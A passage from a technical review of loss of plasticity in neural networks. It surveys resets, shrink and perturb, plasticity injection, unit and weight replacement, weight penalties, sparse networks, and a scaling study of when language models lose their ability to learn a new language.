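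This could help a developer choose between checkpoints once the new objective is known and some labeled examples exist. The developer cannot use it during the original training to tell whether the network is becoming harder to retrain for an objective not yet specified. The guarantee also covers only one update, while the slow directions that Prakash and colleagues describe can determine how much training the new objective needs over thousands of updates.

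## Resetting layers and whole networks

A reset replaces some or all of a network's trained weights with fresh random ones. It removes dead units, oversized weights and near-identical units together, so a developer can try it without knowing which of them is slowing the network's learning. But it also removes whatever the network had stored in those weights.

### Periodic resets

Nikishin and colleagues proposed the standard version in their 2022 paper on primacy bias. At fixed intervals, they give the last few layers of an agent's networks, or all the layers, new random weights. They also clear the optimizer's running averages for those weights but keep the replay buffer. The agent then immediately resumes collecting experience and training.

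They tried this on three agents. SPR plays Atari games, SAC controls simulated robots from measurements such as joint angles, and DrQ controls simulated robots from images.

| Agent | Tasks | Layers replaced | Interval (steps) | Score without resets | Score with resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPR | 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | 10 robot tasks | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
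| DrQ | 19 robot tasks | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

On the robot tasks, the score is the total reward in an episode, which can reach about 1,000. Atari scores are rescaled so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. In Breakout, for example, random play earns 1.7 points and the human player earns 30.5, so SPR's 16.9 points become 0.53.

Nikishin and colleagues combined the results using the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. A plain average would have made resets look much better on Atari, with a rise from 0.58 to 0.91. More than half of that rise came from one game, Up N Down, where SPR's score went from about 8,900 to 60,200.

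Each score in the table is the best that the agent achieved across several training settings. SAC's best result without resets came from one update per step, and its best result with resets came from nine, so the second agent also did far more training. The effect of resets depends strongly on this number, as SAC's scores show when the other settings stay the same:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
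| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Resets appear to lower the score at one update per step, although the uncertainty ranges with and without resets overlap. At higher replay ratios, they let the network benefit from an amount of training that would otherwise ruin its performance.

### Relearning from the buffer

After a reset, SAC often regains its earlier performance within a few thousand steps, even though all its networks start again from random weights, because the replay buffer still holds the agent's past experience. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. Clearing the optimizer's moving averages made hardly any difference, because Adam rebuilds them within about a thousand updates.

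This recovery takes little new experience but a lot of computation. At 32 updates per step, a few thousand steps amount to roughly 100,000 updates.

Resets work much less well when the agent has lost most of its old experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained Double DQN for 200 million frames on each of 57 Atari games, with a replay buffer that held only the latest 4 million. Resets brought no significant improvement, and the best version was the mildest they tried, a single reset of the last layer. They suspect that the buffer was too small for the agent to recover quickly. In the earlier Atari experiments, SPR's buffer held everything the agent had seen.

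Resets are harder to use with PPO, which has no replay buffer. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) applied periodic resets to PPO on a simulated ant, and performance collapsed after each one.

A reset therefore does little lasting harm only if the network can relearn what it lost from stored data. If the objective changes, the buffer still contains rewards for the old one. The recorded states and actions may still be useful, but only if someone can calculate the rewards they would earn under the new objective.

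### Shrink and perturb

A milder method keeps part of the trained weights. Ash and Adams proposed it as a remedy for the warm-start problem, under the name "shrink and perturb." Before training on new data, they replace the weights $\theta$ with

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta + \gamma\,\theta^{\text{init}},$$

where $\theta^{\text{init}}$ are fresh random weights, $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is usually small. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ this is an ordinary warm start, and with $\lambda = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ it is a full reset.

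Shrinking the weights can leave a classifier's predictions unchanged. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases or normalization, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies all the output scores by $\lambda^L$. The class with the highest score stays the same, but the network's confidence falls. Suppose a three-layer network gives two classes scores of 6 and 2, or 98% confidence in the first. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the scores shrink to about 1.3 and 0.4, and confidence falls to 70%.

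Ash and Adams think the method works because of this loss of confidence. A warm-started network already fits its old examples, so they produce much smaller gradients than new examples do. Lower confidence raises the loss on the old examples and brings the two sets of gradients closer in size. Shrinking only the last layer did not close the accuracy gap. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking did not close it either, and also made training much slower.

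In the main test, a ResNet received CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time and trained on all the images it had so far. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and a noise scale of 0.01, it matched the accuracy of networks retrained from random weights at every stage and trained much faster. Some smaller values of $\lambda$ gave better accuracy than fresh networks and still saved time.

In another experiment, the second dataset replaced the first, which is closer to retargeting. Ordinary pretraining often helped when the second dataset was small, but starting from random weights was often better when it was large. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of the two, so a developer would not need to know in advance which would work better. The experiment measured final accuracy, not how many updates retargeting takes.

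The method did not help Double DQN in the long Atari runs. The best setting that Nikishin, Oh and colleagues found used no shrinking ($\lambda = 1$) and very little noise.

### Plasticity injection

To restore plasticity without disturbing what the agent currently does, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues developed plasticity injection. They split the network into early layers, which turn an input $x$ into features $z$, and a "head" $h_\theta$ made up of the remaining layers. At the moment of injection, they freeze the old head and add two identical copies of a new, randomly initialized one. The output becomes

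$$h_\theta(z) + h_{\theta'_1}(z) - h_{\theta'_2}(z),$$

where only $\theta'_1$ and the early layers continue to learn. If the old head predicts 5.0 and each new copy predicts 0.3, the output is still $5.0 + 0.3 - 0.3 = 5.0$. If training then moves the first copy's prediction to 1.1, the output rises to 5.8. The number of trainable weights also stays the same, so a later improvement is unlikely to come from a larger trainable network.

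The effect of injecting new weights after 25, 50 or 100 million frames varied widely across the 57 Atari games. From the learning curves, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues judged that performance improved consistently in 12 games, improved slightly in 18, barely changed in 24 and worsened in 3. They ran each setting only three times. A single injection at 50 million frames gave a combined score 20% higher than resets, shrink and perturb, or wider layers.

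Injection can also help diagnose why an agent has stopped improving. In Phoenix, injection doubled the stuck agent's final score, which suggests that the network had been the obstacle. In Assault, the agent got stuck at about 2,800 points with or without injection. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues watched a recording of a better player and saw that enemies start to arrive from the sides at around that score. The agent had learned earlier that shooting left and right was useless, and it didn't explore those actions again when they became necessary.

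The frozen heads take up memory and slow training, but a developer can start with a small network and expand it later. One injection at 50 million frames gave about the same combined score as using a larger network from the start and saved about 20 hours of training. Further injections helped smaller networks but not those of the standard size.

### Avoiding the drop in performance

A freshly reset agent acts almost at random until it has relearned its task. This may not matter in a simulator, but it could be dangerous in a physical robot. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (Kim, Shin et al., 2023) measured the effect of resets on safety in simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Plain resets slightly increased reward but led to many more safety violations during training, because each reset erased what the agent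 had learned about which states to avoid.

Their solution is to train several agents, usually two, on the same buffer and reset them in turn. Each agent proposes an action, and the system picks one at random, favoring actions given high values by the value network that has trained longest since its last reset. A newly reset agent's action is therefore seldom chosen. On a humanoid running task, plain resets sent performance back to its starting level, while the ensemble showed no significant drop. The ensemble also earned more reward than plain resets on the hazard tasks, with far fewer violations.

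Maheshwari and colleagues go further and never let a newly reset network act. In AltNet, one of two networks acts and learns while the other learns from the same experience. At fixed intervals, AltNet resets the acting network and swaps the two networks' roles. With one update per step, the interval is 100,000 steps, so a reset network trains for that long before it acts again.

They compared the methods on four robot tasks by average reward over the whole of training, a measure that counts every temporary drop:

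| Method | One update per step | Four updates per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC without resets | 430 | 409 |
| Plain resets | 467 | 565 |
| Reset ensemble | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

AltNet's advantage over the ensemble is modest. Their 95% confidence intervals were clearly separate in only two of the eight combinations of task and replay ratio. AltNet's gains do not seem to come from extra weights, since it did about as well when its two networks together were no larger than a single SAC network.

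AltNet's performance can also depend on stored data. On a task with a running four-legged robot, called the ant, performance fell when Maheshwari and colleagues cut the buffer from a million steps to 400,000. With PPO, however, AltNet worked without a buffer and earned nearly twice as much reward on the ant as PPO alone. The reset network could learn from the fresh experience of its trained partner instead of stored data, but this requires a partner that still performs well.

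### Choosing when and how much to reset

How many layers to reset, and how often, varies from task to task. Resetting the whole network worked well for SAC but noticeably harmed SPR, an Atari agent. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that Atari agents lose more from a full reset because learning useful features from the screen is a large part of their task. They recommend 3 to 10 resets per run. The first usually helps most, and on some tasks one is enough. But Ma and colleagues found that ten resets worked badly for a four-legged robot and had to use five. Stopping resets too early can also hurt performance. AltNet's performance on a similar task declined when its resets ended after 400,000 of a million steps.

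Agents that are already learning well may not benefit from the interruptions that resets cause. On the running-cheetah task, where SAC already did well at high replay ratios, resets brought no major benefit. In Maheshwari and colleagues' experiments with one update per step, plain resets lowered average reward on that task from 616 to 530. Bordne and Biedenkapp also found no improvement on their easiest task, the two-legged walker.

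Other changes to training, such as data augmentation, can make resets less necessary. Ma and colleagues found that resets greatly helped agents that learned from images without augmentation. With augmentation, resets helped only slightly and sometimes did harm. But in Nikishin and colleagues' tests, DrQ, which also uses augmentation, still gained a great deal from resets.

Network design also matters. *SimBa* (2024) introduced an architecture that let SAC keep improving as the replay ratio rose from 2 to 16, even without resets. Adding resets improved performance further.

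Combining remedies can also work less well than using one alone. In Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments with noisy observations, resets alone did better than resets combined with layer normalization at every noise level. With noisy actions, the combination did better.

### What a successful reset proves

If an agent improves after a reset while keeping its buffer, its old weights were probably limiting its performance, but the improvement does not show what was wrong with them. A reset also changes the agent's behavior for a while, which could help it explore. AltNet provides some evidence that exploration is not the main explanation, because it improves performance without letting newly reset networks act. Using four networks instead of two brought no further gain, so a greater variety of policies does not seem to be the main benefit either.

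Partial resets can improve generalization even in networks that never had to learn a new task, so an improvement doesn't prove that earlier training had damaged the network's ability to learn. In *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 15,000 image classifiers on datasets that never changed. They applied shrink and perturb at intervals and kept the total number of updates about the same. The method raised a ResNet's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.8% to 88.8% when it was the only measure against overfitting. With carefully tuned augmentation, weight decay and learning-rate schedules, accuracy was 94.7% with the method and 95.0% without it. When some training labels were wrong, the method helped significantly even alongside those measures.

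However, ordinary methods for reducing overfitting do not reproduce the effect of resets in reinforcement learning. In Nikishin and colleagues' tests, SAC scored 412 with a penalty on large weights and 219 with dropout, compared with 501 for the unmodified agent. None of the 11 penalty strengths they tried undid the damage from heavy priming. These results make it less likely that resets work only by keeping weights small, although a penalty applied at every update may also interfere with learning in ways an occasional reset does not.

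Plasticity injection is a cleaner test because the agent's behavior does not change at the moment of the intervention. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues also checked that the benefit came mostly from the new weights and not from changes to the optimizer's averages. They still call restored plasticity their best interpretation rather than a proven cause. A negative result is also ambiguous, because if an agent's value estimates have diverged, injection preserves the wrong predictions, and the agent may fail to recover even though its network was the problem.

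## Replacing little-used units and restraining weights during training

After a layer or a whole network is reset, the system has to relearn what it lost. Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, an algorithm that avoids this by replacing one little-used unit at a time while the rest of the network keeps learning. It adds an extra step after each update of ordinary gradient training.

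### Continual backpropagation step by step

The extra step has to find units that the network can spare. For each hidden unit $i$, the algorithm keeps a running utility

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's current output and $w_{ik}$ is its outgoing weight to unit $k$ in the next layer. A unit has low utility if it is nearly silent or if the next layer hardly uses its output. For example, a unit with an average output of 2 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.01 has a utility of 0.02. A unit with an average output of 0.1 and outgoing weights that add up to 1 has a utility of 0.1. The dormancy score, which compares only outputs, would rank these two units the other way round.

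After each gradient update, the algorithm goes through every hidden layer and does the following:

1. It adds 1 to each unit's age and updates its utility.
2. It counts the mature units, whose age is above a maturity threshold, multiplies their number by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running total.
3. Once the total exceeds 1, it replaces the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the total.
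4. It gives the new unit random incoming weights from the original distribution, outgoing weights of zero, and an age and utility of zero.

The running total is necessary because the replacement rate is so low. In class-incremental CIFAR-100, the rate was 0.00001 and the last hidden layer had 512 units, so the algorithm replaced $512 \times 0.00001 = 0.00512$ units per update, or about one every 200 updates. While the network was learning its first five classes, that meant one replacement every eight passes through the data. But the whole experiment took about 1.05 million updates, so the algorithm made about 5,400 replacements in this layer, more than ten times the number of units.

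Each unit in the next layer sums the products $h_i w_{ik}$, so a new unit whose outgoing weights $w_{ik}$ start at zero adds nothing to the sum, whatever its output. Replacing a unit therefore changes the network's predictions only by removing the old unit's contribution, which was small.

The new unit can still learn. The gradient for its outgoing weight to unit $k$ is the error signal at unit $k$ multiplied by $h_i$, which is generally not zero when the new unit is active. Its incoming weights receive no gradient at first, because the error signal reaches them through the outgoing weights, which start at zero. They begin to learn once the outgoing weights have changed.

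A new unit starts with zero utility, so without the maturity threshold the algorithm would probably replace it immediately. Dohare and colleagues set the threshold to 100 updates for Continual ImageNet, 1,000 for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for the simulated robots.

### Results on images and simulated robots

Dohare and colleagues compared three methods on Continual ImageNet: continual backpropagation, shrink and perturb, and L2 regularization, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss as a penalty. All three maintained plasticity over 5,000 tasks, and continual backpropagation was the most accurate.

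The long-trained network's final accuracy was only slightly better than a fresh network's, but it learned much faster. On the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while a completely reinitialized network needed about 125. Long training had therefore made the network much faster to retarget, with a retargeting cost of 0.08. The new tasks were very similar to the old ones, though, and long training might help less with a less familiar objective.

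On class-incremental CIFAR-100, the standard L2 penalty was not enough to prevent loss of plasticity. Shrink and perturb reduced it, and continual backpropagation eliminated it, reaching a final accuracy of 76.1% on all 100 classes.

L2 regularization was also not enough on the shuffled MNIST images. It stopped the weights from growing, but units kept dying and the representations became less varied. Shrink and perturb almost solved the problem, but only within a narrow range of noise levels. Continual backpropagation showed no decline over a wide range of replacement rates. Dohare and colleagues report in their 2023 preprint that it also worked on a small, slowly changing prediction task with every activation function they tried, using either plain gradient descent or Adam.

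The evidence from reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because Dohare and colleagues report results only for continual backpropagation combined with a slight L2 penalty. Without the penalty, performance depended too strongly on the other settings. In the ant task with changing friction, PPO largely kept its plasticity with L2 alone or with the combination.

With constant friction, the combination kept improving for 50 million steps. L2 alone prevented the collapse only at a strength of 0.001, which kept the weights so small that the agent got stuck with mediocre behavior. The combination needed only a tenth of that strength. The two-legged walker's performance declined with L2 alone but not with the combination. Shrink and perturb was not markedly better than L2 on the ant.

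However, when Grieco and colleagues tested the ant without random sampling, an L2 penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with replacing units, so it is unclear how much replacing units adds to a well-chosen penalty for agents like these.

### Recycling dormant units

Sokar and colleagues developed a similar method, ReDo, for agents with a replay buffer. At regular intervals, it finds every unit whose dormancy score is at or below a threshold and gives it random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. The number of replacements therefore varies, whereas continual backpropagation replaces units at a nearly constant rate. With a threshold of zero, ReDo does not change the network's output on the inputs used for the check, because it replaces only units that output zero on those inputs. A threshold of 0.1 gave better results but slightly changed the network's output.

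Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo with DQN on 17 Atari games. As they raised the replay ratio from 0.25 to 2, the ordinary agent's performance collapsed, while the agent with ReDo improved. At a replay ratio of 1, ReDo did better than weight decay and periodic resets of one layer, which did about equally well. ReDo also improved performance more than making the network four times as wide.

ReDo's success depends on replacing the right units. When Sokar and colleagues recycled randomly chosen units or the most active ones instead, performance collapsed.

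Each group also tried the other's approach and preferred its own. When Sokar and colleagues chose units using continual backpropagation's utility measure, the results were similar to or worse than those with their dormancy score. Dohare and colleagues combined ReDo with an L2 penalty on the ant task. The combination performed much better than standard PPO, but its performance still declined and was worse than with L2 alone. Dohare and colleagues call this comparison preliminary. Both groups' results could be right, since DQN learns from a large replay buffer and PPO doesn't.

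### Other rules for choosing what to replace

ReDo applies the same standard to every unit in a layer, although some healthy units are active on half of all inputs and others on very few. Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, instead compare each unit with its own past activity. Their method, SNR, resets a unit when its current run of inactivity would be very unlikely at its usual rate of activity. If a unit is active on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that it stays inactive on $n$ random inputs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. With a cutoff of 1%, SNR would reset a unit that is normally active on half of inputs after 7 inactive inputs, and a unit that is normally active on 1% of inputs after about 460.

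Farias and Jozefiak compared SNR with other remedies, including L2 Init, which pulls weights toward their initial values instead of toward zero. With Adam, average accuracy on the last tenth of the tasks was as follows, in percent:

| Method | Shuffled MNIST | Random labels, MNIST | Random labels, CIFAR-10 | Continual ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64 | 11 | 15 | 58 |
| SNR | 88 | 98 | 98 | 85 |
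| Continual backpropagation | 88 | 95 | 33 | 82 |
| ReDo | 85 | 67 | 74 | 80 |
| L2 | 88 | 95 | 97 | 80 |
| L2 Init | 88 | 96 | 98 | 83 |
| Shrink and perturb | 88 | 96 | 97 | 81 |
| Layer normalization | 66 | 11 | 96 | 58 |

SNR was best or tied for best on every problem, but the simple penalties did almost as well. Continual backpropagation's score of 33% on random CIFAR-10 labels is an outlier, given that it scored 96% on the same problem with plain gradient descent.

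The results also depended on careful tuning. A tenfold increase in the main setting of continual backpropagation, shrink and perturb or L2 Init could lower accuracy by 72 points or more, while SNR was much less sensitive to changes in its cutoff. Continual backpropagation therefore looks more fragile here than in Dohare and colleagues' own experiments.

Liu and colleagues replace units as ReDo does but choose them by gradient score. When they doubled the depth of BRO-net, the branched robot-control network, resets based on activity lowered performance, while resets based on gradients still improved it.

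None of these rules covers a transformer's attention layers, which have no units of this kind to replace. Farias and Jozefiak trained a very small transformer on text from *The Tempest*, shuffling the vocabulary for each of 500 tasks. Over the last 50 tasks, the average loss was 3.02 with SNR, no better than the 3.01 without any remedy. With L2 it was 0.31, and with both, 0.26. The best combination, with a loss of 0.09, used SNR for the units and L2 only for the attention weights.

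Replacing units may matter more as transformers grow. In a version with 16 times as many weights, L2 alone left a third of the units inactive at any given time, and adding SNR lowered the final loss from 0.41 to 0.33. But the largest models in the study had only about 5 million weights, so the trend may not continue at the size of practical language models.

Replacing individual weights avoids the problem with attention. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) measures a weight's utility either by its size, $|w|$, or by $|w \cdot g|$, where $g$ is its gradient. The second measure estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. At regular intervals, its algorithm replaces the least useful weights in each layer, either with new random values or with the mean of the initial distribution,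 which is usually zero.

On shuffled MNIST images, this worked better than replacing units when the network had few units per layer or used layer normalization. The two approaches worked equally well in larger networks without normalization. A small network probably has few units it can spare, even if many of its individual weights are unimportant.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also tried vision transformers on class-incremental CIFAR-100. No method did especially well until they changed how layer normalization represents its parameters. Replacing weights then worked best, though some loss of plasticity remained.

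Replacing weights can also help just before a change of task. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) reinitialized near-zero weights in pretrained networks before fine-tuning them. This improved both accuracy and training speed across several architectures and datasets, though more training data helped more. The result suggests that developers can make a network easier to retarget even if they didn't use a special method during its original training.

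### Penalties and limits on weights

L2 regularization keeps weights small, but it doesn't revive dead units. Only the penalty changes a dead ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias, and it shrinks them all by the same factor, so the unit's pre-activation gets closer to zero but stays negative. This helps explain why units kept dying in the shuffled MNIST experiment even though the weights stayed small.

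Farias and Jozefiak prove a related result for a network with a single ReLU unit. They choose a new target that is zero on every input where the unit is currently active. The unit's gradient comes only from those inputs, so training pushes its output toward zero and never moves it toward the inputs where the target is positive. With or without an L2 penalty, the error stays above that of a unit that always outputs zero.

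If an idealized detector resets the unit whenever it becomes nearly inactive, one of the random resets eventually gives it a better starting point, and the average error falls toward zero. The proof uses an extreme case of retargeting, in which the new target opposes the old behavior. But in a wide network, other units might already be active on the right inputs.

L2 Init changes the point toward which the penalty pulls. As Klein and colleagues give it, the training loss becomes

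$$L(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the network's initial weights. If a weight receives no gradient from the task, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies its distance from its initial value by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01 and a $\lambda$ of 0.01, that distance halves about every 3,500 updates. A weight that matters to the current task stays closer to its trained value, because the loss pulls it back whenever it drifts. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023), which introduced the method, therefore describes it as a smooth reset of weights with low utility. In its experiments, L2 Init reduced the loss of plasticity significantly more than standard L2 did.

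That advantage is not consistent in transformers. When Farias and Jozefiak trained a vision transformer on Continual ImageNet, its accuracy on the training images of late tasks was 92% with L2 Init and 81% with L2. But on the shuffled Shakespeare text, L2 Init ended with a loss of 1.53, five times that of L2. The language models in the 2026 study by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues lost plasticity even with a standard amount of ordinary weight decay.

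L2 Init may also hold a useful weight too close to a starting value unrelated to the task. Klein and colleagues describe a variant that sorts the initial and current weights before comparing them, so it preserves only their overall distribution. If three weights start at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 and end at 0.1, −0.1 and 0, the squared distance is 0.06 under L2 Init and zero under the variant.

Other methods limit the weights without pulling them toward a chosen point. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* sets any weight outside a fixed range to the nearest limit and leaves the rest unchanged. This reduced plasticity loss and helped agents learn at high replay ratios. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* scales the weights down slightly at every step and proves that this keeps them bounded and balances their size between layers. The rescaling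 improved results in warm-starting, on sequences of tasks and on single tasks.

Layer normalization limits the size of a network's signals but doesn't stop its weights from growing. In Farias and Jozefiak's comparison, it almost solved the problem of random CIFAR-10 labels but made little or no difference on the other three problems with Adam. This fits with Lyle and colleagues' finding that normalization works best when combined with weight decay.

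### Sparse networks

A network can also start with fewer connections. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed randomly selected weights before training and never restored them. They used SimBa, which already includes layer normalization and shortcuts between layers, on four difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs.

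Dense networks performed worse as their size increased beyond about 17 million weights. In the value network of a dense agent with 109 million weights, more and more units became dormant and the gradients collapsed during training. A dense agent with 4.5 million weights had neither problem. In image classification, by contrast, larger networks lose less plasticity.

The large networks kept their ability to learn when Ma and colleagues removed most of their weights. On the harder tasks, these sparse networks earned up to 40% more reward than dense networks of the same size. A large sparse network also did better than a smaller dense one with the same number of trainable weights, so the benefit did not come only from having fewer weights. Removing most of the weights from the 4.5-million-weight network hurt its performance, probably because too few remained.

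Resets greatly improved the large dense agents but did not help the sparse ones, and may have hurt them slightly. This suggests that the sparse networks had lost little plasticity. Gradients from different examples also interfered less with one another in the sparse networks, which may be part of the reason. However, each agent learned only one task, so the experiments don't show whether a sparse network would need less retraining for a new objective.

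### Does lasting plasticity require randomness?

Dohare and colleagues write in *Nature* that only algorithms that continually inject diversity into a network keep it plastic indefinitely. They conclude that sustained deep learning requires "a random, non-gradient component."

Some of their own results contradict this. L2 regularization injects no randomness, and its penalty is another term in the loss that gradient descent minimizes. Yet the network with L2 was still improving after thousands of Continual ImageNet tasks, and L2 largely preserved plasticity on the ant with changing friction. It fell short on CIFAR-100, on the shuffled MNIST images and in the two-legged walker. The results better support the weaker claim, which Dohare and colleagues also make, that small weights reduce the loss of plasticity and added variability reduces it further.

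L2 Init is a stronger counterexample. It adds no new random values, yet in Farias and Jozefiak's tests it matched or beat continual backpropagation on all four problems with Adam, though it was 1 to 4 points behind on three of them with plain gradient descent. On the vision transformer, L2 Init reached 92% and continual backpropagation reached 70%. Robine and colleagues' offsets, which keep units active without replacing any weights, also prevented the decline on CIFAR-100.

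L2 Init relies on the network's initial random weights, and Ma and colleagues' sparse networks rely on a random choice made before training. So the variety in a fresh network may well be important, but an algorithm can preserve it or return to it instead of continually adding more.

New randomness can still be necessary in special cases. For example, ordinary gradient descent could not separate exact copies of units in Joudaki and colleagues' networks. An L2 penalty cannot separate the copies either, because it treats them alike. L2 Init could, but only if the two units had different initial weights.

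## Learning a new language after long pretraining

Most of the networks in these experiments classify small images, play games or control simulated robots. Farias and Jozefiak trained a transformer on text, but the model was tiny and the text had a scrambled vocabulary. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary language models also lose plasticity when they train on natural text, and whether larger models keep it longer.

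### Eight languages and a Vietnamese probe

They trained transformers of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (weights and biases). These counts leave out the embedding table, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. The vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so including the table brings the smallest model to 54 million parameters.

The models learned to predict the next token in English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order. They trained on 5 billion tokens of each language in turn, so a full cycle took 40 billion tokens. The longest runs lasted 48 cycles, or 1.92 trillion tokens. Each language's training set held only 100 billion tokens, so some text must have repeated after 20 cycles, but all eight models had started to decline by then.

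After each cycle, the researchers probed a copy of the model with 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese. During the probe they measured the loss on held-out Vietnamese text every 95 updates, about 100 times in all. Their score is the area under the resulting curve (AUC). The areas they report lie between about 2.6 and 3.1, so they are in effect the average loss over the probe:

$$\text{AUC} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i,$$

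where $L_i$ is the loss at the $i$-th of $n$ measurements. Lower is better. Suppose one checkpoint has losses of 5.0, 3.0, 2.6 and 2.5 at four points in the probe, and another has 5.0, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5. Both start and end at the same loss, but the first has an average of 3.28 and the second 3.63, because the first learned faster.

A checkpoint can also get a low area by starting the probe with a lower loss, so the score still reflects prior knowledge as well as plasticity.

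### Early improvement, later decline

For each model, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report the percentage change since the first cycle,

$$100 \times \left(\frac{\text{AUC}_k}{\text{AUC}_1} - 1\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of cycles completed. All eight models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, and the smaller ones generally did so sooner. The 5-million and 12-million models declined right after the first cycle, while the 83-million model kept improving until the seventh.

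The larger models first improved, because training on other languages helped them learn Vietnamese. The area fell by 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% in the 314-million-parameter model before it began to rise. As in Dohare and colleagues' experiments, the loss of plasticity may have started before the turning point.

These are small changes. In a separate comparison, the researchers pretrained the three smallest models on one language at a time and then probed them. The area differed by 1.7% to 2.0% between the best and worst languages, as much as the entire improvement in the largest model. Model size had a far larger effect, with the area 12% lower for the 27-million-parameter model than for the 5-million-parameter model. The decline in these models is a modest slowdown, far milder than the simulated ant's collapse.

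The study does not report how many extra tokens a late checkpoint needs to reach a given loss, so we can't use it to estimate how much more training retargeting takes. It also used one learning rate per model size, tuned on fresh models. Berariu and colleagues narrowed the warm-start gap by raising the learning rate, and a different rate might have helped the late checkpoints here too.

### A scaling law for the onset

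One probe per cycle was too coarse to date the turning point, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues added more. To limit the noise from differences in transfer, they probed only after Chinese, German and Russian, which help with Vietnamese about equally. They then averaged each three neighboring measurements and took the lowest point of the smoothed curve as the onset of plasticity loss. A power law fitted to the eight onsets gave

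$$T = 0.000013 \times P^{0.8269},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters without the embedding table and $T$ is the number of task instances, each being 5 billion tokens of one language. The last column of this table gives the value of the formula for each model.

| Parameters (millions) | Observed onset (task instances) | Tokens at onset (billions) | Onset from the fitted law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
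| 5 | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 | 138 |

The law puts the onset of the decline at about 360 task instances, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with one billion parameters, and at about 1,800 instances, or 9 trillion tokens, for one with seven billion. Doubling a model's size multiplies the amount of training before the decline by $2^{0.8269}$, or about 1.77. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays plasticity loss but is unlikely to prevent it.

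The predictions for larger models are much less certain than the formula suggests, because one billion and seven billion parameters are 3 and 22 times the size of the largest model in the study. The fit is also loose within the tested range. The study identifies the 12-million and 53-million-parameter models as possible outliers, and the 53-million model lasted 54 task instances, while the formula predicts 32.

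They also tried other curves. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well as the power law, with an $R^2$ of 0.891 against 0.897, and a logarithmic curve reaches 0.829. The power law best predicted each model's onset from the other seven, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the curves diverge widely outside the tested range. At seven billion parameters, the onset would be at about 12.6 trillion tokens on the straight line and about 0.9 trillion on the logarithmic curve.

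Even the diminishing returns are uncertain, because they depend on the exponent being below 1. The estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.10, so an exponent of 1, which would mean that the onset grows in proportion to model size, is only about 1.7 standard errors away.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect called catastrophic overtraining. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues find some outside support for their law in this result. The effect appeared at model sizes and token counts compatible with the law, but the models in that study trained on a fixed mixture of data and did not switch abruptly between languages.

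### A constant mixture of languages

To test whether switching languages caused the decline, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages and probed them on Vietnamese after every 5 billion tokens. All three still lost plasticity eventually, and the larger ones again lost it later. Developers don't train language models on one language at a time, so this result is more relevant to ordinary pretraining than the main experiment.

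The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to fall back to its first score on the constant mixture, and 320 billion when the languages alternated. The mixture might do less damage, but the first probe also came after 5 billion tokens in one experiment and 40 billion in the other. A first score measured after only 5 billion tokens is probably easier to beat.

This test used no models with more than 27 million parameters, so the claim that standard pretraining eventually reduces plasticity in large language models needs other evidence.

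### Weight size, dormant units and attention

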